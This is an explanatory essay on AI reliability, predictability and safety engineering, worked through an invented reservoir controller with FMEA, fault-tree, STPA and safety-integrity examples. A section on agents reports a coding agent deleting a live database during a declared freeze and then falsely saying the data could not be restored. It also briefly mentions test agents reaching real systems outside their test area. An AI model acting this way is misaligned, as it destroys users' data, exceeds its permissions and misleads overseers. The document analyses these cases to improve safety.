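# Reliability and predictability of AI systems as a criterion of safety for people, society and nature

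## What reliability, predictability and safety mean

Reliability engineering studies how often, and under what conditions, a system stops doing what its users need. Safety engineering studies how systems injure people or damage property and surroundings, and how designers can prevent it. Both fields developed around machines such as aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, and now also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), including software that predicts or acts based on patterns in data. Some AI systems only answer questions, but an AI agent takes actions through tools or machines over several steps, so its mistakes can have effects before anyone sees them.

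The standard definitions of reliability and safety give little support to the common assumption that a reliable system is safe. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes both definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from two international standards bodies. Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and under stated conditions. Safety means that a system should not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". Only the safety definition mentions anything that can be harmed. A system is reliable if it meets its requirements, which can be as narrow as keeping to a timetable.

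### An invented reservoir

Suppose a water authority puts an AI controller in charge of a reservoir's release gates. This case and all its figures below are invented. Every hour the controller reads the rain forecast, the lake level and the river gauges, and sets how far the gates open. A sudden release can drown people downstream. A town gets its drinking water from the lake and will run short if the controller empties it before a dry summer. The river's fish need a flow that neither dries out their spawning beds nor washes the eggs away.

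One version of this system, the punctual controller, follows its release schedule exactly. At six on a Saturday morning in July, it opens the gates to the prescribed width, as it has every Saturday for years, and the water rises over a floodplain where forty people are camping. Nothing has crashed, the gauges are accurate, and the gates have moved as commanded.

The unreliable controller shuts down several times a week. Each time, the gates settle at a small opening that keeps the river flowing without flooding anyone.

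### From fault to harm

Engineers who work on dependable computing describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect, such as a corroded gauge, a wrong line of code or, in a model that learns from data, a kind of storm missing from the training data. A fault can lie dormant for years until something activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system, such as a lake level that reads half a metre too low. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it is required to do, or does it by forbidden means, as when the low reading causes the gates to stay shut while the lake fills.

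The next link is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm if other conditions also hold. A full lake behind closed gates is a hazard, and harm follows if the rain keeps falling. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that contain machine-learned models, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement without recognising pedestrians. This makes a collision possible, though on most days no pedestrian steps into the robot's path.

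In everyday talk about AI, "error" also means any wrong output. The two uses are broadly compatible, because a wrong forecast from the model is an error inside the larger system and becomes a failure only if the gates move in response to it.

The punctual controller is harder to fit into the chain, because no component failed before the rising water and occupied tents created a hazard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object to failure-chain models of accidents partly for this reason. They argue that most software-related accidents stem from mistaken requirements, and that the program did what its programmers intended. The chain can be kept if a mistaken requirement counts as a fault that someone made long before the gates opened, but "fault" then covers everything that nobody foresaw, and counting broken parts will not reveal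 such faults.

### What the usual metrics count

Accuracy, uptime and mean time between failures each cover a short stretch of the chain, and all of them stop before harm.

Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. If a controller's inflow forecast is right in 99 percent of hours, it is wrong in about 88 hours a year. The percentage does not show whether those hours were scattered across calm nights or fell together during a single flood of nearly four days.

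Uptime measures availability, which Mostia's *Process Automation Reliability vs. Safety* defines as the probability that equipment is operational at any given moment. At 99.9 percent uptime, the controller is out of action for almost nine hours a year. The punctual controller may well have perfect uptime even though it floods the campsite.

Mean time between failures is operating time divided by the number of failures. Five failures in a year of 8,760 hours give a mean of 1,752 hours. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the probability of running for a time *t* without one is

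R(t) = exp(−t / mean time between failures),

which comes to about 91 percent for a week of 168 hours. The assumption of randomness suits worn bearings better than it suits learned models or bad designs, where the same kind of storm can bring back the same mistake every time. The figure also counts each failure as one, whether the gates stuck slightly open or emptied the lake.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose measuring it as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. For example, one controller might have a 10 percent chance each day of a violation of severity 1, and another a one in 100,000 chance each day of a violation of severity 10,000. Both score 0.1, but a town that could easily absorb the first violation might not survive the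 second. This danger from rare events with very severe consequences is called tail risk, and averages hide it. Pan and colleagues consider it common for AI agents to have mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones.

Better accuracy makes accidents less likely because there are fewer mistakes to cause them. But *Safety* points out that when a mistake eventually happens, it does as much damage as before unless something else in the system limits the harm.

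### Does safety need reliability?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, argues that engineers have long confused reliability with safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

Her argument that reliability is not sufficient for safety starts with the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they sent spurious signals, normal noise for the legs, to the onboard software. The software engineers had learned that such signals would mean touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case with AI, in which no single component appears to have failed: a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language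 model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Leveson argues that a whole system can be reliable yet unsafe, in answer to the objection that the lander as a whole failed, whatever its parts did. Her example is a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant achieves its mission of making chemicals but violates a constraint on how it may do so, which is that it must not harm its neighbours. Measuring the plant's output would not reveal this violation.

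She finds the same pattern in organisations. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Those who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each acted on the information they had, without seeing how their decisions combined. The same could happen at the invented dam if one office sets the release schedule and another licenses the campsite below it.

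Leveson argues that reliability is not necessary for safety, citing fail-safe designs, in which a broken part leaves the system in a harmless condition, and operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and the accident still happened. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage can be worse. *Safety* borrows this example and adds the remedy, a thinner tank with a relief valve.

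Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, so she concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. Taken literally, this is too strong, because her own definition of reliability includes the operating conditions. She presumably means conditions that affect the mechanism, such as heat or load, whereas a crowd does not affect whether the gun fires.

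NIST's position is less opposed to this view than it appears from its diagram of trustworthy AI. The diagram puts "valid and reliable" at the base, as a necessary condition, with safety among the characteristics above it. ("Valid" means that objective evidence confirms the system meets the requirements of a specific use.) But NIST calls reliability necessary for trustworthiness, which is broader than safety and also includes security, privacy and fairness. It does not claim that reliability is enough for safety, and it asks those who measure reliability to consider that some failures do more harm than others.

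Leveson and NIST agree that the punctual controller is not safe. Leveson would call it reliable but unsafe, and NIST would call it untrustworthy because it lacks safety, even if it meets the base condition for trustworthiness. They differ on the faltering controller, which Leveson can call safe but NIST cannot call trustworthy, however few people it hurts. The water authority would probably side with NIST, because the controller it bought does not work for much of the week.

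Whether safety requires reliability then depends largely on the fallback state, the condition a system moves to when it can no longer operate safely. The small gate opening is harmless because the invented dam also has a spillway, an open channel that carries off surplus water without software. The spillway is a protection layer, a barrier outside the AI model that stops or limits harm after the model has erred. Without it, a shutdown during a three-day storm would fill the lake to the top of the dam, and people would be safe only while the controller kept working. Leveson allows for such cases by counting air traffic control and healthcare among the systems whose mission includes safety. Her claim that reliability is unnecessary therefore holds best for systems with a harmless fallback state, while NIST's ordering is close to right for safety as well when a system has none.

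Backup equipment does not remove the problem, because several components can fail at once for one shared reason, which is called a common-cause failure. Dulac and colleagues cite a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off newly installed oil plugs. Three gauges at the dam could likewise fail together if they had the same manufacturing defect.

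NIST may still change its account. In August 2026 the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, but no new version had been released. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. As NIST reports it, that instruction does not mention the definition of safety. The word "environment" in that definition comes from the international vocabulary.

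### Predictability

Predictability is how well people, or the system itself, can tell in advance when and how it will fail. NIST does not list it as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI, but it affects how the dam must be staffed. If the faltering controller shuts down whenever ice covers a gauge, the authority can send an operator on freezing nights. If nobody can find a pattern in the shutdowns, an operator has to stay by the gates all year, even if the number of failures is the same.

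Several narrower terms describe how an AI system behaves from one run or situation to the next.

| Term | Meaning | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of the same task give the same result | The same forecast and lake level always lead to the same gate setting |
| Robustness | Performance holds when wording, tools or surroundings change | Settings stay sound after the authority replaces a river gauge |
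| Calibration | Stated confidence agrees with the actual rate of success | Of the forecasts with a stated confidence of 90 percent, about nine in ten prove right |
| Discrimination | Confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on those that fail | Confidence is lower for the forecasts that turn out wrong |

None of these properties is enough to make a system safe. A dam controller that always releases water on schedule is consistent, and a camper downstream who has read the schedule could predict the flood to the minute, but the flood would still be dangerous.

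### What a reliability claim must state

Pan and colleagues consider a reliability claim valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The statement "The controller is 99.9 percent reliable" includes none of these, so nobody can check it yet.

The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable ways of working, including unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools, as well as wrong results. This choice can change whether the punctual controller counts as reliable. It has never failed if failure means only departing from the schedule, but the Saturday release is a failure if the definition also includes raising the river at the campsite by more than 20 centimetres in an hour. A broad definition thus brings reliability much closer to safety. Leveson's objection still applies, though less strongly, because the definition covers only the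 harms that someone thought to include.

Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and then abstains or refers the matter to a person. A controller that stops because its gauges contradict each other and calls the duty engineer may therefore count as reliable rather than faltering, but one that stops because its software crashed does not. The rule needs some limit on how often a system may abstain, because otherwise a controller that never opened a gate could be rated perfectly reliable.

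The operating envelope consists of the users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. At the dam it might include inflows up to 400 cubic metres per second with all four gauges working, and exclude ice. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. A developer can therefore make a system look more reliable by narrowing the envelope, even though inflows of 500 cubic metres per second still reach the dam.

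Evidence comes from tests before deployment and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It has to include exposure, the amount of use over which engineers count failures, measured in units such as miles, hours or tasks, because two dangerous releases in a week are a much worse record than two in a decade. Pan and colleagues add that evidence holds only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same. If the authority replaces the controller's forecasting model, it has to retest whatever the change affects, because its years of records describe the old configuration.

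## Analysing errors: how a failure turns into harm

To prevent harm, engineers need to know which errors can cause it and how. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out what would happen if each part failed, taking one part at a time. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that Leveson developed, they look for dangerous commands, including those from equipment that is working perfectly. Applying all three methods to the invented reservoir produces noticeably different analyses of its dam.

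### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table in which each row describes one way a part can fail, with the cause, the effect and the means of detecting it. Many versions add scores from 1 to 10 for the failure's severity (S), how often it occurs (O) and how hard it is to detect (D). Three rows for the dam might look like this.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Means of detection | S | O | D | S × O × D |
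|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow forecast far too high | A kind of storm missing from the training data | The controller opens the gates wide to make room, and the river floods the campsite | Internal check against the upstream river gauges | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Lake level reading out of date | A data link freezes and repeats an old, high value | The controller releases a surge from a lake that has already fallen, and the river floods the campsite | Internal check of the reading's time stamp | 9 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
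| Gate does not close fully | A worn seal | A little drinking water leaks away | Monthly inspection | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

Filling in the written columns is useful in itself because it can reveal a defect before it hurts anyone. For example, whoever fills in the second row has to ask whether the level readings have time stamps, so the authority would learn if they were missing.

The last column is less trustworthy. It ranks one route to a flood that could drown forty people level with a leaking seal, and the other route well below it. The scores are ordinal, which means they only show order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is three times worse. Multiplying the scores treats them as real quantities anyway. If the authority renumbered its severity scale so that deaths scored 10 instead of 9, the bad forecast would rise to 80 and overtake the leak,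 although nothing at the dam had changed.

Carmakers avoid the multiplication by using a table from their functional safety standard, ISO 26262. Analysts put each hazardous event into classes for severity, for the probability of the driving situation and for controllability, which is how easily the driver can prevent harm. They then read the required safety level from the table. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it. An event in class 2 for all three gets no safety level, while an event with severity 1, probability 4 and controllability 2 gets level A, the lowest of four, even though both would multiply to 8. The table still rests on somebody's judgement, but people can see and dispute each judgement.

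Controllability matters a good deal when a learned model fails. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the same classes to neural networks that interpret camera images for self-driving cars. It puts a late response in the worst class for controllability because the driver has no time to take over. A falsely detected obstacle is one class better because the driver may be able to regain control. The campers would have similar control if a siren sounded early enough for them to leave.

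Another weakness of an FMEA is that each row covers only one failure. A bad forecast leads to the campsite flooding only if the internal check also misses the error, and the table has no row for that combination.

### Fault tree analysis

Analysts use fault trees to study such combinations. They write the unwanted event at the top, here a command that releases a dangerous surge, and connect the causes beneath it with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

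At the reservoir, a bad inflow forecast or a stale level reading can start the trouble, so an OR gate joins them. The dangerous command goes out only if the internal check misses the error as well, which calls for an AND gate above. The controller reviews the gates every hour, but a decision here means a command that actually moves them, and the controller issues about 1,000 of those a year. Suppose that the forecast is dangerously wrong in 0.0008 of decisions, that the level reading is dangerously stale in 0.0002, and that the check misses one such error in ten. Then

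P(dangerous command) = (0.0008 + 0.0002) × 0.1 = 0.0001 per decision.

Adding the first two probabilities slightly overstates the result because it double-counts the decisions in which both go wrong, but these are rare enough to ignore. At 1,000 decisions a year, the expected number of dangerous commands is 0.1 a year, or a long-run average of one every ten years. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous command in any particular ten years is about 63 percent. Not every dangerous command would cause deaths, because on a January night the same surge would cross an empty floodplain. Whether one in ten years is rare enough depends on the tolerable rate, which the authority has to set separately.

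The tree shows where spending would help most. Halving the number of stale readings lowers the total by a tenth, while halving the number of errors the check misses lowers it by half.

But multiplying by 0.1 is safe only if the check misses one error in ten whatever the cause of the error. Suppose the check compares the forecast with a second forecast from the same weather service instead of with the river gauges. When the service gets a storm wrong, both forecasts are wrong, and the check misses the error every time. The probability of a dangerous command becomes 0.0008 + 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.00082, or about one every fifteen months. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes dangerous commands eight times as likely even though the three numbers at the bottom of the tree have not changed. The same problem can arise when one AI agent checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which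 agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates the chance that both fail.

The probability that the forecast fails is harder to estimate than the probability that a valve fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. A neural network cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates, so the 0.0008 has to come from the record of the whole forecasting model, and it holds for storms like those in the record. The paper's other objection applies more to agents than to a dam controller. An agent may reach its objective by a route that its designers never considered, and such a route would be missing from their fault tree.

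### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method in four stages. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could cause those actions.

A loss is any harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and analysts describe it without naming a cause. At the reservoir, the losses are deaths downstream, a town without drinking water and a ruined spawning season. Four hazards could bring about those losses:

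- The river rises faster than people on the floodplain can leave.
- The lake stands so high that it could overtop the dam.
- The lake falls below the reserve for a dry summer.
- The flow dries out the spawning beds or washes the eggs away.

Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. The first hazard becomes a rule that the river must never rise faster than people on the floodplain can leave.

The control structure is a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The operations office writes the release schedule. The controller follows it, adjusts for forecasts and levels, and commands the gates. The gauges send back the state of the lake and the river. A different office licenses the campsite. The diagram has no line from the campsite to the controller or the operations office, so neither receives information about whether people are camping there.

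The analysts then consider four ways in which each command in the diagram could be unsafe. For the command to open the gates, they might find the following.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example at the reservoir | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The controller leaves the gates shut while a storm fills the lake | Lake too high |
| The command itself causes the hazard | The controller opens the gates while people are on the floodplain | River rises too fast |
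| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The controller opens the gates before the siren has sounded | River rises too fast |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The controller keeps the gates open until the summer reserve has gone | Lake too low |

At this stage, analysts do not consider how likely these events are or whether a safeguard already exists. They look at causes in the last stage. Mylius includes broken equipment, faulty algorithms and what STPA calls a flawed process model, meaning that a human or automatic controller relies on a picture of the situation that is no longer accurate.

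The punctual controller's Saturday release fits that description. The operations office wrote the schedule when the floodplain was empty. In July, the licensing office opened it to campers for the first time, and no procedure required either office to tell the other. At six on Saturday morning, the forecast was good, the level reading was up to date, and the release passed the internal check because it matched the schedule. The release flooded out the forty campers, although every component worked and both offices followed their rules.

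None of this appears in the fault tree, because the tree begins with a bad forecast or a stale reading. If the campsite stays full all summer, the dangerous release will happen every Saturday, but the calculated frequency will still be one in ten years, which is correct for the causes the tree includes. The authority could close the campsite on Fridays, move the release or install a siren, but a better forecasting model would make no difference.

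Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm analyse a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception system decides whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver lets go when someone needs to steer, even though no hardware has broken and the software has run as written. In their analysis of malfunctions, they gave unintended activation the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. In a second analysis, of hazards that arise without a malfunction, they found a possible severe injury that a driver can normally, but not always, avoid. The two analyses led to different obligations although they used the same severity and controllability classes. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining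 risk was too high, so whether it really was is still an open question.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot replace the fault tree where a rate is needed. Another objection is that it takes time. In response, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers made that judgement in hindsight, and the incidents were interruptions to online services, so the pilot is better evidence that STPA requires a manageable amount of work than that it prevents injuries.

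### Four levels and a deleted database

When the system is an AI agent, the control structure includes the agent's loop of gathering information, choosing an action and checking the result. Pan and colleagues sort the failures of such agents into four diagnostic levels, which a real accident illustrates.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live (production) database after he had declared a freeze and instructed it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,100 companies. The agent then generated a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion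 unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

The component level covers the model, its data and the software that serves it. Errors at this level include wrong predictions, unsupported statements and the agent's false message about recovery. Pan and colleagues place an Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares at this level too.

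In the operating loop, each output may look plausible while the sequence of steps goes wrong. An agent may choose the wrong tool, skip a validation step, retry without limit or ask for help too late. No check stopped Lemkin's agent between proposing a deletion and carrying it out.

Agent conduct is about whether the agent's actions stayed within its permissions and respected honesty, privacy and human oversight. The deletion broke the freeze, so it would have been a failure of conduct even if the agent had chosen its command carefully and executed it perfectly.

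The network and governance level covers the connections between agents and the arrangements people make around them. This case involved only one agent, but the governance was weak. An agent working on a half-built application could write to live data, and the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which left the agent's permissions unchanged. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent's rules must become permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot waive. Replit made this kind of change when it separated the databases.

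Sorting the accident by level helps identify a different repair for each one. A better model might delete databases less often, while an agent without write access to the live database could not delete it at all. But the boundaries between levels are loose. Excess permission can be classed as a problem of conduct or of governance, and Pan and colleagues accept that a severe incident may span all four levels. Some of their classifications are also debatable. In cybersecurity tests where agents reached real systems outside the test area, they put the discovery of a way out at the component level, although finding one may show that the model was working well.

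The levels also help separate evidence about causes from the agent's own account. Lemkin's agent generated an explanation that it had panicked. Pan and colleagues warn that a model can produce a fluent account of its reasoning afterwards, whatever process led to the action. Logs of commands and permissions are better evidence, and they would show the missing barrier whether or not anything like panic occurred.

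Pan and colleagues have also adapted FMEA to AI, and their row for unsafe actions closely fits this accident. It lists unclear procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of a rollback as typical causes, and an attempted destructive command as a warning sign. The controls include minimal permissions and human confirmation. Their table has no scores to multiply. They had the advantage of hindsight, since they compiled it in 2026, after several accidents of this type.

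### Applying the methods to general-purpose AI

A dam controller has one main job, whereas a large language model may draft a contract in one conversation and operate a computer in the next. Mylius applied STPA to an existing plan for the safe use of a language-model agent inside an AI company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the plan had not spelled out. He does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them, and the plan was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison favours STPA. His study demonstrates the method, but the trial he recommends to companies would be a proper test. In it, one or two people would apply STPA to a real system and compare the results with the hazards already on the company's list.

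He argues for trying it partly because companies' published safety frameworks in 2025 described no systematic way to identify hazards. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but without a systematic method it is hard to check whether the search for hazards was complete.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate the probability and severity of each path to an accident. In their version, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they consider how the system could cause harm by doing something badly or by doing it too well. They break each path to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. This avoids the error in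 the second fault tree, which treated dependent events as independent.

The final estimates use broad categories, with six levels of severity, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and nine of likelihood, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report then shows the highest level in each group instead of an average, so that many mild scenarios do not obscure a severe one. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a method and a workbook, which was still in early user testing when they described it. They do not present a measured accident rate for any AI system, and they left full case studies for later.

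Others have handed much of the work to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model lists the losses, hazards and controllers, and ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it out. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots guard against overlooking a type of unsafe action, but the model writes the list of controllers and commands freely, and a command missing from that list gets no slots. In the reservoir example, if the model left out the licensing office, the table would look complete but omit the campsite.

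### How far analysts agree

If two teams analyse the same system and find different hazards, a safety decision may depend on which team the company hired. Neither of the two 2025 studies shows how often this would happen. Mylius did the analysis himself and did not compare it with a second analyst's. Wisakanto and colleagues ask team members to make separate estimates, then examine the reasons for any large difference and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. They warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible, and they leave measuring consistency to future studies.

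Studies of related tasks give some idea of how closely assessors will agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of cases and came within one level of each other in 96.7 percent. They differed mostly on controls that were described in writing but left no file to inspect.

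Agreement was higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people rated threats after practising on two examples. They answered detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its overall severity from the answers. The calculated severity fell in the same band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings. The narrow questions probably helped, but the match shows only that the raters agreed with one another and with the original rater, who could have been wrong.

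*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that when three experts rated an AI system's responses on mental health, only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The experts agreed least on the items with the highest stakes. They differed consistently because they held different views of what such a system should do, and more training on the scoring sheet would not remove that disagreement. An ecologist and a flood engineer at a dam might disagree about the severity of a lost spawning season for the same reason.

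In all three studies, people scored what they were given. Hazard analysis also requires people to identify the hazards, and they can agree closely on the severity of those listed even if they have all missed the same one.

### What the analyst cannot list

Every row, branch and scenario in these analyses starts with someone's idea of what could go wrong. STPA makes the search more orderly, but the operations office would find the campsite only if someone taking part knew about it or thought to ask who uses the floodplain. Wisakanto and colleagues add that examples can narrow the search, because assessors may stay close to the categories they are given. Inviting campers, fishermen and the town's water engineers to the analysis would probably uncover more hazards at the reservoir than using a longer form.

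The difficulty grows with a general-purpose system, which has no fixed list of functions. The reservoir controller's main command can be unsafe in four ways, and a small team can go through them in an afternoon. Nobody can do the same for everything a language model might write or every tool it might operate. The broad survey by Wisakanto and colleagues covers a sample of these possibilities, and they do not claim that it deals with dangers nobody has thought of. A company can get something close to a fixed list by limiting what the deployed system can do. An agent that can only read a customer's order and propose a refund has few commands to analyse, though the analysis then covers that deployment and not the underlying model.

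Incident databases, which collect reports of harm and near misses involving AI, can help analysts find some of the failures they did not foresee. An analyst can check whether the FMEA or the control structure covers each reported accident. For example, a coding agent deleted live data during a code freeze in July 2025, so anyone analysing such an agent now has good reason to include that failure. Engineers can also use the reports in corrective-action loops, in which they repair a system and check the repair. But the reports depend on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to an AI system and choosing to publish it, so the databases are likely to overrepresent accidents with a famous victim or a striking screenshot.

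Incident reports cannot show how often an accident happens. Lemkin's story shows that a coding agent could delete a production database despite being told to change nothing, but not how many sessions there were in which agents with similar access left the data alone. The story would be the same if agents deleted data in one such session in a thousand, which would call for an immediate halt, or in one in a hundred million, which might not. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want registries to record exposure as well, such as the number of deployed systems, hours of work or tool calls, because failure rates in the field cannot be calculated without it.

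## Deciding which harms count and how rare they must be

The fault tree for the invented reservoir gave an average of one dangerous command every ten years. Whether that is rare enough depends on how bad the harm would be and how much of it people will tolerate. Engineers turn those judgements into a numerical target, so that the designer knows how much protection to build and the inspector knows what to check.

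### From a harm to a target

The water authority derives a target in four steps. It classifies the severity of the harm, states how often it would tolerate a harm that severe, estimates how often the harm would happen without protection, and requires the protection to reduce that frequency to the tolerable level.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives an example severity scale with four categories: minor injuries at worst, major injuries, one death, and several deaths. A flood that reaches forty campers belongs in the top category. On the same scale, an event that kills several people is unacceptable in any circumstances if it happens more often than once in 100,000 years. If it happens less often than that but more than once in a million years, it is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the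 improvement is worth.

Suppose that the authority adopts the boundary as its limit and tolerates 0.00001 fatal floods a year. The controller issues 0.1 dangerous commands a year, and the authority cautiously assumes that every one of them would kill. Then

required risk reduction = 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000.

The barriers outside the controller may let through at most one dangerous command in 10,000. A limit of one fatal flood in 100,000 years means that, over a dam's working life of 50 years, the chance of such a flood is about one in 2,000.

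The required reduction is only as accurate as the frequency used to calculate it. If the internal check relies on the same weather service as the forecast, the controller issues 0.82 dangerous commands a year and the required reduction factor rises to 82,000. If people occupy the floodplain for only a tenth of the year, the authority could argue for a factor of 1,000 instead, but not if the storms that cause forecast errors come mostly in summer, when people are there. The scheduled Saturday release floods the site ten times in a ten-week camping season, so the required factor is a million. Moving the release to another day would cost less than a barrier that achieves this reduction.

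### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they may fail dangerously. The permitted failure ranges differ between functions that act only when needed and functions that operate continuously. In the table, 10⁻³ means one in a thousand, and each decrease of one in the exponent makes failure ten times rarer.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction at low demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
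|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means that the function has to act no more than once a year, as with an emergency cut-off that stops a dangerous gate movement. Such a device does harm only if it fails when it is needed, so the measure is its probability of failure per demand. A controller that runs continuously can do harm at any time, so its limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The two columns are not interchangeable. At SIL 3, a cut-off may miss up to one demand in 1,000, while a continuous controller may fail dangerously no more than about once in 1,140 years.

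The reservoir's factor of 10,000 falls on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. One barrier at the best end of SIL 3 would meet it with no margin, so the authority would do better to divide the factor among several independent barriers. Without any barrier, the controller itself would have to meet the limit of 0.00001 a year, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour (0.00001 ÷ 8,760 hours), close to the strictest figure in the table.

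A level applies to a whole safety function, such as "detect a rapid rise in the river and stop the gates". The claim "this software is SIL 2" is incomplete because the software is only one part of the function. The numbers in the table cover only the function's dangerous failures, and the calculated probabilities come mainly from hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For design mistakes, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter as the level rises, such as testing every path through the code. These methods suit learned models badly because a model's mistakes come from millions of learned values. A test can run every line of the model's code and still reveal very little about how it will behave in an unfamiliar storm.

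### Cars and aircraft

Carmakers rate each hazard by its severity, its controllability and the probability of the driving situation, rather than starting from a tolerable frequency. In the ISO 26262 table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, severity runs from no injuries (0) to life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive (3), and controllability from generally controllable (0) to difficult or impossible to control (3). The probability of the driving situation runs from 1 to 4. (The standard calls this "exposure", which here does not mean the amount of use over which engineers count failures.) The ratings together place the hazard on one of four levels, and the highest, D, requires the top class on all three scales. Unintended airbag deployment is an example of D, a brake light failure of B, and the loss of both rear lights of A.

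The level in the table depends only on the sum of the three classes: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Adding makes sense if each step on a scale stands for roughly the same multiple of risk, though the classes are described in words and leave room for argument. A failure that could cause a fatal injury in a frequent situation gets level B if the driver can easily control it. If the driver has stopped paying attention and can no longer control it, the level rises to D, although the failure is no more frequent and the injury no worse. For this reason, Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the level of some systems.

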